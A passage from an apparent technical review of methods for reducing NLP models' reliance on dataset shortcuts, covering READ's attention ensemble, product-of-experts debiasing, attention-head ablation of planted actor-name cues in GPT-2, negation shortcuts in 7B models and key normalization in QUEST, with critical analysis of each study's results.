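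A brief search found no test from 2025 or 2026 of a weak-model ensemble on larger language models. Korakakis and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, but only with InterpoLL, which raised T5-3B, the largest, from 78.9 to 84.5 percent accuracy on HANS. Very small bias models are still used. *DBR* (2025) trains a one-layer network for one epoch on 1,000 to 3,000 examples, and gives it only the words in each example that look most like shortcuts.

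*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) looks for the shortcut in the weights of instruction-tuned language models. It takes the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, splits it into components by size and keeps only the largest, on the hypothesis that the shortcut is mostly in the smaller ones. The method fails when an artificial marker predicts the label perfectly, because the model then learns only the marker during fine-tuning, and compression can at most return it to its original state. Weak-model ensembles have the same limit as DRiFt here. In Sanh and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of the PoE model also dropped as an artificial cue approached perfect reliability.

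## Residual attention debiasing: an ensemble inside the attention layers

The ensembles described so far combine two models' predictions and affect attention only indirectly. In July 2023, Wang and colleagues published residual attention debiasing (READ), which also combines the two models' attention. During training, some of the main model's layers mix its attention weights with those of a biased model. After training, the main model uses only its own attention weights. As with PoE, the reasoning is that if the biased model already supplies part of the attention, the main model should learn the rest, or residual, which should contain less of the shortcut.

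### The case against debiasing only the logits

For an NLI pair, PoE changes the error signal on three logits, and this signal passes back through the layers to the weights that produce queries and keys. Wang and colleagues argue that because logits are highly compressed, the signal may carry little information about attention by the time it reaches the lower layers, but they did not measure whether this happens. Ordinary fine-tuning also trains these weights only through the logits, and they evidently still learn the cue.

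The argument is stronger for one-stage PoE because the biased classifier shares lower layers with the main model, and its loss trains those layers to pass on the cue. This doesn't happen when the weak model has separate weights.

Wang and colleagues suggest that too much attention between the premise and the hypothesis could make a model depend on word overlap, and too little could leave it judging the hypothesis alone. *QUEST* (2026) gives some evidence that attention can get stuck on a spurious token, though its experiment used an artificial task without text. The model had to find one unusual vector in a sequence and extract the answer stored with it, but in biased examples it could look for one particular vector instead, which was easier. In the runs that failed, the keys of the biased answer tokens grew longer during training. A longer key can produce larger dot products and so attract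 more attention.

### Separate queries and keys, shared values

In each layer that READ modifies, the two models take the same input vectors and use the same matrix to compute values. Each has its own query and key matrices, so each computes its own attention weights. They also have separate classifiers, and share the other weights in these layers. With aₘ for the main model's attention and a_b for the biased model's, the ensemble attention is

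aₑ = (1 − α)aₘ + αa_b

Wang and colleagues set α to 0.1 for all three tasks. The average is meaningful because the two models share the values V. This gives aₑV = (1 − α)aₘV + αa_bV, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the vectors that the two attention patterns would produce. If the models had separate value matrices, a weight of 0.6 on "not" would multiply a different vector in each.

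The extra matrices and classifier add 5.3 million parameters (4.8 percent) to BERT-base, and the researchers discard them after training. A second set of query and key matrices has about 1.2 million parameters per layer, so the total is consistent with four modified layers and one additional classifier.

Training minimizes the same two losses as one-stage PoE, the cross-entropy of the combined prediction p̂ and that of the biased model's own prediction b. In READ, the first loss treats a_b as a constant as well as b. Only the second can change the biased model's queries, keys and classifier, so the ensemble can't adjust them to suit itself. The computation uses a different attention pattern depending on the prediction it needs:

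| Prediction | Attention in the modified layers |
|---|---|
| Main model's, during training | Ensemble attention, aₑ |
| Biased model's, during training | Biased attention, a_b |
| Main model's, after training | Main attention, aₘ |

Suppose there are only two tokens, and the first is the cue. The biased attention is (0.8, 0.2), and training has arrived at an ensemble attention of (0.6, 0.4). Solving the equation for the main attention gives

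aₘ = (aₑ − αa_b)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, the setting Wang and colleagues used, the main model's attention weights are (0.52/0.9, 0.38/0.9), or about (0.58, 0.42), so dropping the biased part moves each weight by only about two percentage points. With α = 0.5, they are (0.4, 0.6), and the other token gets more weight. Dropping the biased part can never move a weight by more than α, because aₑ − aₘ = α(a_b − aₘ) and the two patterns can differ by at most 1 on any token.

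### Why READ averages attention instead of multiplying it

READ multiplies the two models' predictions, as PoE does, but multiplying their attention made training unstable and caused the models to fail. Wang and colleagues report this in a footnote, without scores, and give an example with two tokens. The ensemble attention is (10⁻⁸, 1 − 10⁻⁸) and the biased attention is (10⁻⁶, 1 − 10⁻⁶), so both practically ignore the first token.

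Because the ensemble multiplies the main and biased attention, the main attention must be proportional to the ensemble attention divided by the biased attention. That ratio is 10⁻⁸/10⁻⁶ = 0.01 for the first token and almost exactly 1 for the second, so the main attention is about (0.01, 0.99) after rescaling. The footnote gives (0.99, 0.01), which would mean that the main model puts nearly all its attention on a token that gets almost none in either the ensemble or the biased model. That result follows only if the two tiny numbers are swapped, so that the ensemble gives the first token 10⁻⁶ and the biased model gives it 10⁻⁸, a ratio of 100 to 1.

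The argument holds despite the mistake. Attention regularly gives uninformative words weights close to zero, and a product makes the main attention depend on the ratio of two such weights, even when both are too small to matter. Averaging avoids this dependence. With the exchanged numbers and α = 0.1, the main attention on the first token would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is still negligible.

### Results on the three tasks

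Wang and colleagues trained BERT-base for five epochs on each task and kept the version with the best ID accuracy. The table shows F1 for QQP and PAWS, and accuracy for the other datasets. READ's results are averages over five runs, with standard deviations. The last column uses the product p̂ instead of the main model's prediction.

| Test | BERT | READ | READ, ensemble prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
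| MNLI | 84.8 | 79.6 ± 0.7 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| HANS | 60.2 | 73.1 ± 0.7 | 64.8 ± 1.2 |
| FEVER | 87.0 | 79.2 ± 1.9 | 84.3 ± 1.1 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 57.7 | 68.7 ± 2.1 | 55.3 ± 1.8 |
| QQP | 88.4 | 84.5 ± 0.3 | 87.7 ± 0.0 |
| PAWS | 44.0 | 46.7 ± 1.7 | 44.8 ± 0.7 |

READ gained 12.9 points on HANS and 11.0 on FEVER-Symmetric, far more than the variation between its runs, but lost 5.2 points on MNLI and 7.8 on FEVER. On paraphrases, it gained 2.7 points on PAWS and lost 3.9 on QQP.

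READ's gain on PAWS is small. For comparison, Wang and colleagues converted an earlier confidence regularization result from Utama and colleagues (91.0 percent accuracy on paraphrases and 19.8 percent on other pairs) into an F1 of 46.1. These figures are consistent if F1 refers to the paraphrase label and about 28 percent of the test pairs are paraphrases. A program that always answered "paraphrase" would then score 44.0, the same as plain BERT. The PoE model from the same earlier experiment would score 47.6, slightly higher than READ, but Wang and colleagues left that model out of their comparison.

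Wang and colleagues suggest using the ensemble prediction when in-distribution accuracy matters more, since it needs no further training. It recovers most of the lost accuracy on all three tasks. But on HANS it loses 8.3 of the 12.9 points that READ gained, and on FEVER-Symmetric it does worse than plain BERT. To choose between the two predictions, a user would have to know in advance whether the cue still holds in the new data.

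### Comparison with other methods on BERT

The comparison also includes three methods that aren't ensembles. Masked debiasing removes weights that contribute to biased predictions, DCT reduces biased features through contrastive learning, and kernel-whitening transforms sentence vectors to remove correlations between spurious features and predictions. All scores except those for plain BERT and READ come from earlier papers. A dash means Wang and colleagues list no score.

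| Method | Cue known? | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | – | 84.8 | 60.2 | 87.0 | 57.7 |
| Reweighting | yes | 83.5 | 69.2 | – | – |
| PoE | yes | 83.0 | 67.9 | – | – |
| DRiFt | yes | 81.8 | 66.5 | 84.2 | 62.3 |
| Confidence regularization | yes | 84.3 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 60.5 |
| Calibrated bias-only model (MoCaD) | yes | 84.1 | 70.7 | 87.1 | 65.9 |
| PoE with TinyBERT | no | 81.4 | 68.8 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
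| Shallow BERT as weak model | no | 82.3 | 69.7 | – | – |
| Calibrated shallow BERT (MoCaD) | no | 82.3 | 70.7 | – | – |
| One-stage training by Ghaddar and colleagues | no | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 |
| Masked debiasing | no | 82.2 | 67.9 | – | – |
| DCT | no | 84.2 | 68.3 | 87.1 | 63.3 |
| Kernel-whitening | no | – | 70.9 | – | 66.2 |
| READ | no | 79.6 | 73.1 | 79.2 | 68.7 |

READ has the highest score on both challenge sets and the lowest on both ordinary ones. It leads the next method by 1.9 points on HANS and by 2.5 on FEVER-Symmetric, where its standard deviation is 2.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to an inherent trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and robustness. Other results in the table give some reason to doubt that the trade-off has to be this large. With a known cue, the calibrated ensemble gained 8.2 points on FEVER-Symmetric and lost nothing on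 FEVER. Among methods that don't specify the cue, DCT gained 5.6 points on FEVER-Symmetric, also with no loss on FEVER.

The table has no row for one-stage PoE trained with the same code but without the attention ensemble. The closest is the one-stage method by Ghaddar and colleagues, which isn't a product of experts. The table therefore can't show how much of READ's gain comes from the attention ensemble and how much from PoE.

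Comparing scores across papers is also risky because plain BERT's score on HANS varies so much. It was 60.2 percent for Wang and colleagues, about 52.4 percent for Ravuru and Srivastava, and 55.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.2 over five runs, in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024). The best method in each paper improved on its own baseline by about the same amount, 12.0 to 12.9 points. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, a variant of PoE, lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI. In their experiments, RoBERTa scored 74.5 percent on HANS without any debiasing, higher than BERT with READ.

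Honda and colleagues also checked how several methods perform when researchers can use only ID data to choose settings. Most of the published gains shrank. Confidence regularization with a shallow model reached 63.7 percent accuracy on HANS and 31.0 percent on PAWS, where plain BERT reached 36.7 percent. JTT, which trains again with more weight on the examples that a first model got wrong, reached only 57.3 percent on HANS. The comparison did not include READ. Wang and colleagues used ID data to choose among READ's training checkpoints, but they don't explain how they chose α or the number of modified layers.

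Honda and colleagues' own method is a different kind of ensemble. It puts 5 to 15 classifiers, called experts, on top of one BERT, along with a router that decides how much each expert counts. An extra penalty encourages the router to send different examples to different experts, in the hope that they will rely on different cues. At test time, the method ignores the router. It takes the lowest probability any expert gives each label, then predicts the label with the highest minimum. Suppose one expert gives (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and a second gives (0.05, 0.55, 0.40). Their average favours entailment, but the minima are (0.05, 0.08, 0.02), so the method predicts neutral. If the first expert favours entailment because of word overlap, the second expert's low probability for entailment keeps the method from predicting it.

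Using the minimum raised accuracy on HANS to 67.2 percent and on PAWS to 55.7 percent, but the standard deviations were 4.6 and 8.5 points. Accuracy fell from 84.4 to 81.0 percent on MNLI and from 91.5 to 83.8 percent on QQP. A user chooses between the router and the minimum after training, so they can switch back to the router on ordinary data and lose almost no accuracy.

Unlike READ, *DBR* acts on the input words. During training it randomly masks words that look like shortcuts, more often in examples where those words alone predict the label confidently, and it penalizes the model if masking changes the prediction. Accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.6 percent on HANS with no loss on MNLI, but only from 55.1 to 59.2 percent on FEVER-Symmetric. *DBR* doesn't include a comparison with READ either.

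### Whether the residual is free of the cue

READ's scores don't establish that it works for the reason Wang and colleagues give, and its equations raise some doubts. The points below come from analyzing those equations, not from experiments.

In PoE, the training labels determine what the product of the two predictions should be. Attention has no such target. Nothing in the loss fixes the ensemble attention at (0.6, 0.4) or anywhere else, and no term rewards the main attention for differing from the biased attention. Because a_b counts as a constant in the first loss,

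∂L/∂aₘ = (1 − α) · ∂L/∂aₑ

If more attention to the cue would lower the loss, the main attention still moves towards the cue, but with a 10 percent weaker signal.

The residual helps only if the ensemble attention is already less lopsided than the biased attention. In the worked example it was, and the main attention moved a little further from the cue. If the ensemble attention were (0.9, 0.1), the main attention would be about (0.91, 0.09), more lopsided than both the ensemble and the biased attention. If the ensemble and biased attention were both (0.8, 0.2), the main attention would be (0.8, 0.2) too, so the residual would still contain the cue. This case counts against Wang and colleagues' reasoning that the residual is free of spurious features because the two models train on the same batches and their attention probably captures similar ones.

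PoE may provide the missing pressure, because it leaves the main model little to gain from attending to the cue, while the second loss pushes the biased attention towards the cue. The ensemble attention would then give the cue less weight than the biased attention does, and removing the biased part would lower that weight slightly further. If so, most of the effect comes from multiplying the predictions, and mixing the attention adds a small correction.

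Another problem is that the main model's classifier and upper layers learn from vectors produced by the ensemble attention, but at test time they receive vectors produced by the main attention alone. PoE also drops the biased model at test time, but its derivation from Bayes' rule explains what the remaining prediction means. Attention has no such derivation, and its output passes through several nonlinear layers, so removing a tenth of the mixture doesn't subtract the cue's effect from the answer. The change in any one layer is small, but changes in several layers could add up and may account for some of the lost ID accuracy. One could test this by running the trained main model with the ensemble attention but without multiplying in the biased prediction.

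Wang and colleagues tested how many layers to modify and found that a few worked best. READ remained effective on HANS and PAWS even when they modified all twelve, which made the biased model as large as the main one. On HANS, this version roughly matched the best earlier method. The researchers conclude that a biased model doesn't have to be weak, because its separate attention lets it concentrate on spurious patterns.

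This result is unexpected, since Sanh and colleagues' main model did worse than guessing on MNLI when the model it was paired with was too strong. Wang and colleagues' explanation is incomplete, because the biased model trains with ordinary cross-entropy and nothing steers it towards spurious patterns in particular. When the models are trained may matter more. Sanh and colleagues trained their weak model first, so it was already confident when the main model began training. In READ both models start together, so the main model gets nearly normal error signals until the biased one becomes confident. The second loss also continues to train the shared weights on every example. Wang and colleagues report this test only for the challenge sets, so any drop in performance on ordinary data is unknown.

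### Whether attention explains a prediction

The most direct evidence about attention is a measurement on PAWS. Wang and colleagues compared the average attention that the CLS token gives, in the last modified layer, to words that appear in both sentences and to words that appear in only one. Plain BERT gave the non-overlapping words 0.25 percentage points less attention than the overlapping ones, while READ gave them 0.27 points more. Each model's difference had the same direction for paraphrases and non-paraphrases. For scale, if 40 tokens shared the attention equally, each would get 2.5 percent.

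A model trained not to rely on word overlap might well pay more attention to the words that differ. But that can't help with the many PAWS pairs that differ only in word order, which may be one reason the gain on PAWS was so small.

Whether the shift explains READ's better scores depends partly on an older dispute about whether attention explains predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned the common practice of treating the words with the most attention as the reason for a prediction. In recurrent networks with a single attention layer, they first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. If attention identified the important words, all three measures should rank words similarly. The average rank correlation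 between attention and gradients, where 1 means identical rankings, was only about 0.4 on SNLI and about 0.1 on a task of sorting newsgroup posts.

They then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and often found ones that had almost nothing in common with the originals. In one negative film review, the network had attended to "waste", but it made the same prediction with nearly all the attention on "was". They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction. Exceptions included detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words clearly indicate the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

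Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these substitute patterns are weaker evidence than they seem. A network learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each example, without a model that would produce them. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention, too. When Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed the weights to be equal for all words, F1 on one news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights on that task gives little evidence about attention on tasks that need it.

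To test whether learned attention contains useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights. They also trained complete models that successfully imitated the original predictions with different attention, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. But when the simpler network used the attention weights from these models, its F1 on film reviews was only 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that people looking for the one faithful account of how a model reached its answer should be cautious.

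The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They agree on the point that matters for READ, which is that training can produce two models with nearly the same predictions and quite different attention. A shift in attention therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a cue. The score on HANS is better evidence, but it doesn't show that attention caused the improvement. Neither paper studied transformers, where attention is probably harder to interpret. In BERT's middle layers, each token's vector already contains information from other tokens, so attention to a non-overlapping word may also bring in information about the overlapping ones. Jain and Wallace suspected such mixing in their recurrent networks, and found much stronger correlations in a simple model without it.

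*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes using saliency methods instead of attention, because they aim to measure directly how much each input word affects the prediction. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, considers the debate unlikely to be resolved soon. Saliency methods could also be applied to READ, for example to check whether overlapping words affect its predictions less than they affect BERT's.

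Even a reliable measurement of attention may track something other than the property of interest. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) found this for scores meant to identify the attention heads responsible for social bias. In an experiment that varied the prompts, the choice of prompt explained 64 percent of the variation overall. Length explained only 1 percent of the variation among responses to the short-answer prompt, although the scores had correlated at −0.95 with a measure based on response length in one model. Even with the prompt fixed, the data could not separate unfair answers from answers that merely named a social group. In the PAWS measurement, non-overlapping words may likewise differ from overlapping ones in position, rarity or part of speech, and any of these could contribute to the shift.

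Changing the attention and observing the result is a better test. *Format as a Prior* (2025) did this for language models given two conflicting pieces of evidence in different formats. It first found that the more unevenly a model divided its attention, the less likely its answer was to reflect both pieces, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.54 in three models. It then forced the total attention on the two pieces to be equal during generation, and the answers reflected both more often. A comparable test of READ would restore BERT's attention to overlapping words in the trained model and measure whether its accuracy on HANS falls.

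### Work on attention since READ

Wang and colleagues released their code, but a brief search found no independent replication of READ, and no direct extension to other kinds of model, up to October 2026. They tested only BERT-base on three English tasks, and suggested that the method might work for generative models such as T5 and GPT-3. They also acknowledged a risk of over-correction, which only α controls.

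Newer methods intervene in attention in different ways. *CAT* (2025) trains large language models using signals about which tokens are causally relevant to supervise attention. This gives attention an explicit target, which READ lacks, but somebody has to supply the causal knowledge. *When Images Speak Louder* (2025) is closer to READ's idea of a biased partner. It deals with models that answer questions about images but rely too much on the text. It masks part of the attention that involves the image to create a more biased "amateur" version of the model, then corrects the original model's predictions by contrasting them with the amateur's.

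## Attention heads that carry shortcuts in generative models

READ is applied during training. Another approach, called ablation, starts with a model that has already learned a shortcut, finds the attention heads that carry the cue to the answer, and switches them off. Much of this work uses generative models such as GPT-2, which predict the next token of a text. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of the prompt is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. The model uses that token to predict the answer, as a BERT classifier uses CLS.

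### Actor names as planted cues

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a cue so that they would know what to look for. They shortened film reviews to two sentences, where possible around an actor's name, and replaced the name in a few of the training reviews. They inserted one actor, called Good, only into positive reviews and another, called Bad, only into negative ones. They used four such pairs of arbitrarily chosen actors, including Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on a prompt that contained the review and the options "A: negative B: positive", and took the letter with the higher logit as its answer.

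Each of about 10,000 test reviews came in three versions, with the original name, the Good name and the Bad name. The table gives average accuracy over four models, one for each pair of actors, at a cue frequency of 0.3 percent.

| Test reviews | Good name | Original name | Bad name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. The paper gives this frequency as 72 of 24,862 training reviews, which is 0.3 percent, but prints it as 0.03 percent in one place.

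At a frequency of 1 percent, the models almost always followed the name, and correctly classified only 1 to 7 percent of negative reviews with a Good name. At 0.1 percent, or about 25 reviews, the result depended on the actor. The Good name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points in two of the models and by less than one point in the other two. At 0.01 percent, the Good name changed accuracy by less than 6 points and sometimes raised it, so GPT-2 probably had no strong associations with these actors from pre-training.

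The cue also lowered accuracy when it had exceptions. Eshuijs and colleagues let one in five reviews with a planted name have the opposite label, and at a cue frequency of 0.1 percent, accuracy on contradictory reviews still fell by 4 points. Real cues, such as word overlap in MNLI, also have exceptions.

More than 99 percent of the training reviews contained no planted name, so the models also had to learn to judge sentiment from the text. They averaged 77 percent on reviews with their original names. The models learned both the shortcut and the intended rule, and followed the shortcut when the two conflicted. Ablation is therefore more likely to work here, because a model without the shortcut can still judge sentiment from the text.

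### Tracing a name to the answer

Each layer of GPT-2 adds several outputs to a token's vector. Some come from the attention heads, and one comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The last token's final vector is the sum of its initial vector and everything the layers have added. Apart from a normalization step, the direct effect of any output z on the choice between the two letters is therefore

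LD(z) = z · (w_A − w_B)

where w_A and w_B are the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits of "A" and "B". LD stands for logit difference. A positive value favours "A", the negative label.

A head with a large LD may be responding to the name or to something else in the review. Path patching separates these possibilities with three runs of the model:

1. Run the review with the planted name and record the logit difference at the end.
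2. Run the same review with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens, and store the output of every head and MLP.
3. Run the first version again, but replace one component's output with the stored one.

If the replacement changes the final logit difference a lot, the component was passing on information about the name. To measure a head's direct effect, the researchers send its stored output straight to the final vector, while the other components still receive the original. To find which earlier components supply that head with information, they replace those components' outputs only in the head's input.

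Eshuijs and colleagues applied this to 200 positive reviews containing the Bad name. Head 11.2 had the largest direct effect, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. They called these heads Label Heads. The first number is the layer, counting from zero, so 11.2 is in the last layer. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed the answer further towards a label. No MLP had a significant direct effect, but when they patched the information reaching the Label Heads, the MLP in the first layer mattered most, and many later MLPs also contributed.

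They propose that the first MLP adds actor-specific features to the name's vector, and that the Label Heads then read those features and add to the last token a vector that favours one label.

To test this account, they ran the reviews with a random name but inserted the stored signals from the planted name along this route only. On positive reviews, the Bad name lowered accuracy from 83.1 to 63.5 percent, and the inserted signals lowered it to 72.1 percent, or 57 percent of the effect. On negative reviews, the Bad name raised accuracy from 72.2 to 88.8 percent, and the inserted signals raised it to 83.6 percent, or 69 percent of the effect. The route is therefore a large part of the mechanism, and the later MLPs, which the test left out, may account for some of the rest.

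Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model decides before it has processed the whole input. This is true of the name's own vector, which already favours a label and cannot contain anything from the words after the name. But the Label Heads act in the last layers, after many layers in which the last token could draw on the complete review. The shortcut therefore seems more like a late addition that outweighs the other evidence than an early decision.

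In models trained with other names and frequencies, they again found heads in the last few layers and MLPs in the first few, but the individual heads differed. Anyone who wants to ablate them must therefore repeat the search for each fine-tuned model. The search is also harder when the cue is rare. As the cue became less frequent, more components were involved, and the most important head eventually no longer distinguished planted names from random ones.

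### Scoring tokens by their effect through the heads

Path patching needs a second version of the input without the cue, so the researcher must already know what the cue is. Eshuijs and colleagues used their findings to design a method that needs only the original text, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads whose output at the last token has a large logit difference in either direction. It then gives each token i the score

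HTA(i) = Σ aᵢ · LD(xᵢW)

where the sum runs over the selected heads. Here aᵢ is the attention that the last token pays to token i in a given head, xᵢ is the token's vector when it enters that layer, and W combines the head's value matrix with the matrix that writes its output. LD(xᵢW) is the push towards a label that the head would take from the token if it gave the token all its attention.

Suppose a head gives an actor's name 0.5 of its attention, and the name's vector would shift the logit difference by 4. The name's score from this head is 0.5 × 4 = 2. A comma that gets 0.4 of the attention but would shift the difference by only 0.1 scores 0.04. HTA therefore avoids one weakness of using raw attention as an explanation, which is that a token can get a lot of attention but barely affect the output.

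The researchers tested whether the scores could distinguish the Bad name from random names in 1,000 positive reviews. HTA ranked the names about as well as LIME, an older method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the text, and better than a method based on gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores than LIME did, which makes it easier to set a threshold with few labelled examples. HTA needs one run of the model, while LIME needed at least a thousand for each review.

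HTA gave high scores to words such as "good" and ratings such as "4/10" in reviews without planted names. In one review, part of the name "Tarantino" scored highest, which may be a natural shortcut. The scores show only which tokens the heads used, so a person still has to decide whether the sentiment should depend on those tokens, as Eisenstein argued for correlations in general.

HTA can also give a high score to the wrong token. In a generative model, a full stop may accumulate information from the sentence before it. If a Label Head uses that information, the full stop gets the high score, even though the evidence came from the earlier words. HTA works best for cues such as names, whose information is in one place.

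### Switching off the Label Heads

Eshuijs and colleagues then ablated the Label Heads in one model and tested it again.

| Reviews and name | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, Bad name | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative, Good name | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Positive, original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Negative, original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Positive, Good name | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Negative, Bad name | 88.7% | 74.8% |

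The average drop in accuracy from a name that contradicted the label shrank from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names barely changed. Accuracy fell by 8.3 and 13.9 points on reviews where the name agreed with the label. This loss matters if the same names keep predicting the same labels, but it is expected when the cue is removed, because a model that ignored the names would score the same on all three versions of a review.

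By that standard, ablation almost removed the Bad name's influence, leaving differences from the original name of 0.8 points on positive reviews and 1.7 on negative ones. The Good name still raised accuracy by 7.2 points on positive reviews and lowered it by 11.3 on negative ones. More of its influence may have survived because the researchers focused on the Bad name when they searched for the Label Heads.

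Neither name came to predict the opposite label, so there is no sign of over-correction here. However, the experiment used a small model with one planted name per class, and Eshuijs and colleagues caution that other kinds of shortcut may work differently. They also note that later heads can compensate when earlier ones stop working. An ablation may then fail even though it targeted the right heads.

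### A shortcut from pre-training

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a naturally occurring shortcut. They gave language models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and checked whether a correct answer like "dog" had a higher logit than a wrong one like "frog". Matching affirmative prompts replaced "not" with "indeed", which made "frog" correct. The dataset had 162 questions, each in four phrasings. The six models each had about 7 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

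The models were right on 92 to 97 percent of the affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. Adding "not" still moved the logits towards the correct answer in at least 95 percent of the pairs. For example, the logit for "frog" might exceed the logit for "dog" by 5 in the affirmative prompt and by 1 in the negated one, so the model would still wrongly answer "frog" in the negated prompt.

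Here models give "not" too little weight, whereas in NLI they gave it too much. The cue is the word "amphibian", which usually appears near words like "frog", and the shortcut is to answer with an associated word whether or not the sentence is negated.

Zhou and colleagues suspected attention in the later layers, so they tested the effect of restricting it. From a chosen layer onward, each token could attend only to itself and to the first token, which contains no meaningful information. They chose this over setting the attention output to zero because the last token already directed 64 to 80 percent of its attention to these two positions, so the restriction was less likely to disrupt other processing.

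| Model | Negated prompts, unchanged | Negated prompts, restricted attention | First restricted layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Restricting attention improved every model by 8 to 21 points, and accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to its original level. But the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. The scores are somewhat optimistic because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model on the same prompts used to report the result. They describe the cause as "shortcut attention heads", but this experiment switched off the attention of whole layers, so it doesn't identify individual heads.

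The layers to restrict have to be chosen carefully. When Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in only a few layers of Llama at a time, accuracy on negated prompts rose for layers near layer 17 but dropped sharply for those near layer 14. Much of the interpretation of negation seems to happen in the earlier layers. The researchers found that for over 80 percent of the prompts, attention in the middle layers promoted words related to the whole negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". Later MLPs then helped turn these words into an answer. That may be why skipping all the later layers, MLPs included, gave lower scores (54 to 62 percent) than restricting only their attention.

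Zhou and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo-2 saved during pre-training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then partly recovered. This suggests that the model first learned which words occur together and only later how negation changes the answer, much as BERT learned the minority examples in MNLI late.

### How attention can lock onto a cue

These two studies show where a shortcut operates in a trained model, but not why the model learned to attend to the cue. *QUEST* offers one explanation. In its artificial retrieval task, tokens with a spurious cue developed longer key vectors. A longer key gets more attention from every query that points roughly in its direction, and because of the softmax, other tokens then get less.

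This also weakens the training signal for the other tokens. Let sⱼ be the attention score of token j before the softmax, aⱼ its weight afterwards, and eⱼ the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Then

∂L/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(eⱼ − Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ)

Because of the factor aⱼ, a token with 1 percent of the attention gets a very small signal, even if the token would be useful. The effect resembles gradient starvation, but occurs inside the attention layer. It also reinforces itself, because each update to a query is a weighted sum of the keys, and each update to a key is a weighted sum of the queries. A long key can therefore lengthen the queries that attend to it, which then lengthen the key further.

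The experiment used a transformer with one layer, one head and ten possible answers. In about half of the examples, nearly the same vector marked the answer. Models that learned to use this vector reached 50 to 80 percent accuracy in training but only 20 to 40 percent on the test. The starvation argument is incomplete, because the vector could not take attention away from the right token in the other half of the examples, which didn't contain it.

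*QUEST* proposes scaling every key to the same length and leaving the queries unscaled. A query can still focus sharply on one token, but a token can no longer attract attention merely by having a long key. With this change, 58 percent of runs across a wide range of training settings learned the correct rule, more than with standard attention. Scaling only the queries let the keys grow longer. Scaling both failed almost every time, probably because the length of a vector was a clue to the right answer in this task.

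The method has not been tested in a comparable way on text. In a language model with 90 million parameters, it slightly improved next-word prediction, lowering perplexity (a measure of error) from 28.9 to 28.5, but this is weak evidence about whether the model relied less on shortcuts.

### Removing heads or training against a biased copy

Ablation helps only if the model has already learned a better rule than the shortcut. The actor-name models could judge sentiment from the rest of the review, and the larger language models had already begun to process negation. If a model had learned only the shortcut, ablation would leave it with no good way to answer. READ, which trains attention alongside a biased copy, instead tries to change what the model learns.

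Ablation also reduced accuracy much less than READ did, by at most 0.3 points on reviews with their original names, compared with 5.2 points on MNLI for READ. But this comparison favours ablation, because the planted names appeared in very few reviews and carried their information in one place. Word overlap affects many MNLI examples and depends on comparing two sentences, so it probably involves more heads. If those heads also match "playing the violin" with "making music", switching them off would remove part of the ability the task requires. READ can instead adjust how much attention each head gives to each token.

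READ doesn't require identifying the heads, but we learn less about the mechanism from its results than from an ablation, which directly tests whether the chosen heads influence the answer. Path patching could show whether the heads that carry information about word overlap affect the label less in READ than in plain BERT.

### Objections to blaming particular heads

A head may score high for a property without causing it. For example, Alam's scores for social bias could not separate unfair answers from answers that merely named a social group. The cause is then non-identifiable, meaning that the data fit more than one explanation equally well. The same can happen with cues in datasets. The method Alam examined scores heads separately on a model's fair and unfair answers, then ablates the heads that score high only on the unfair ones.

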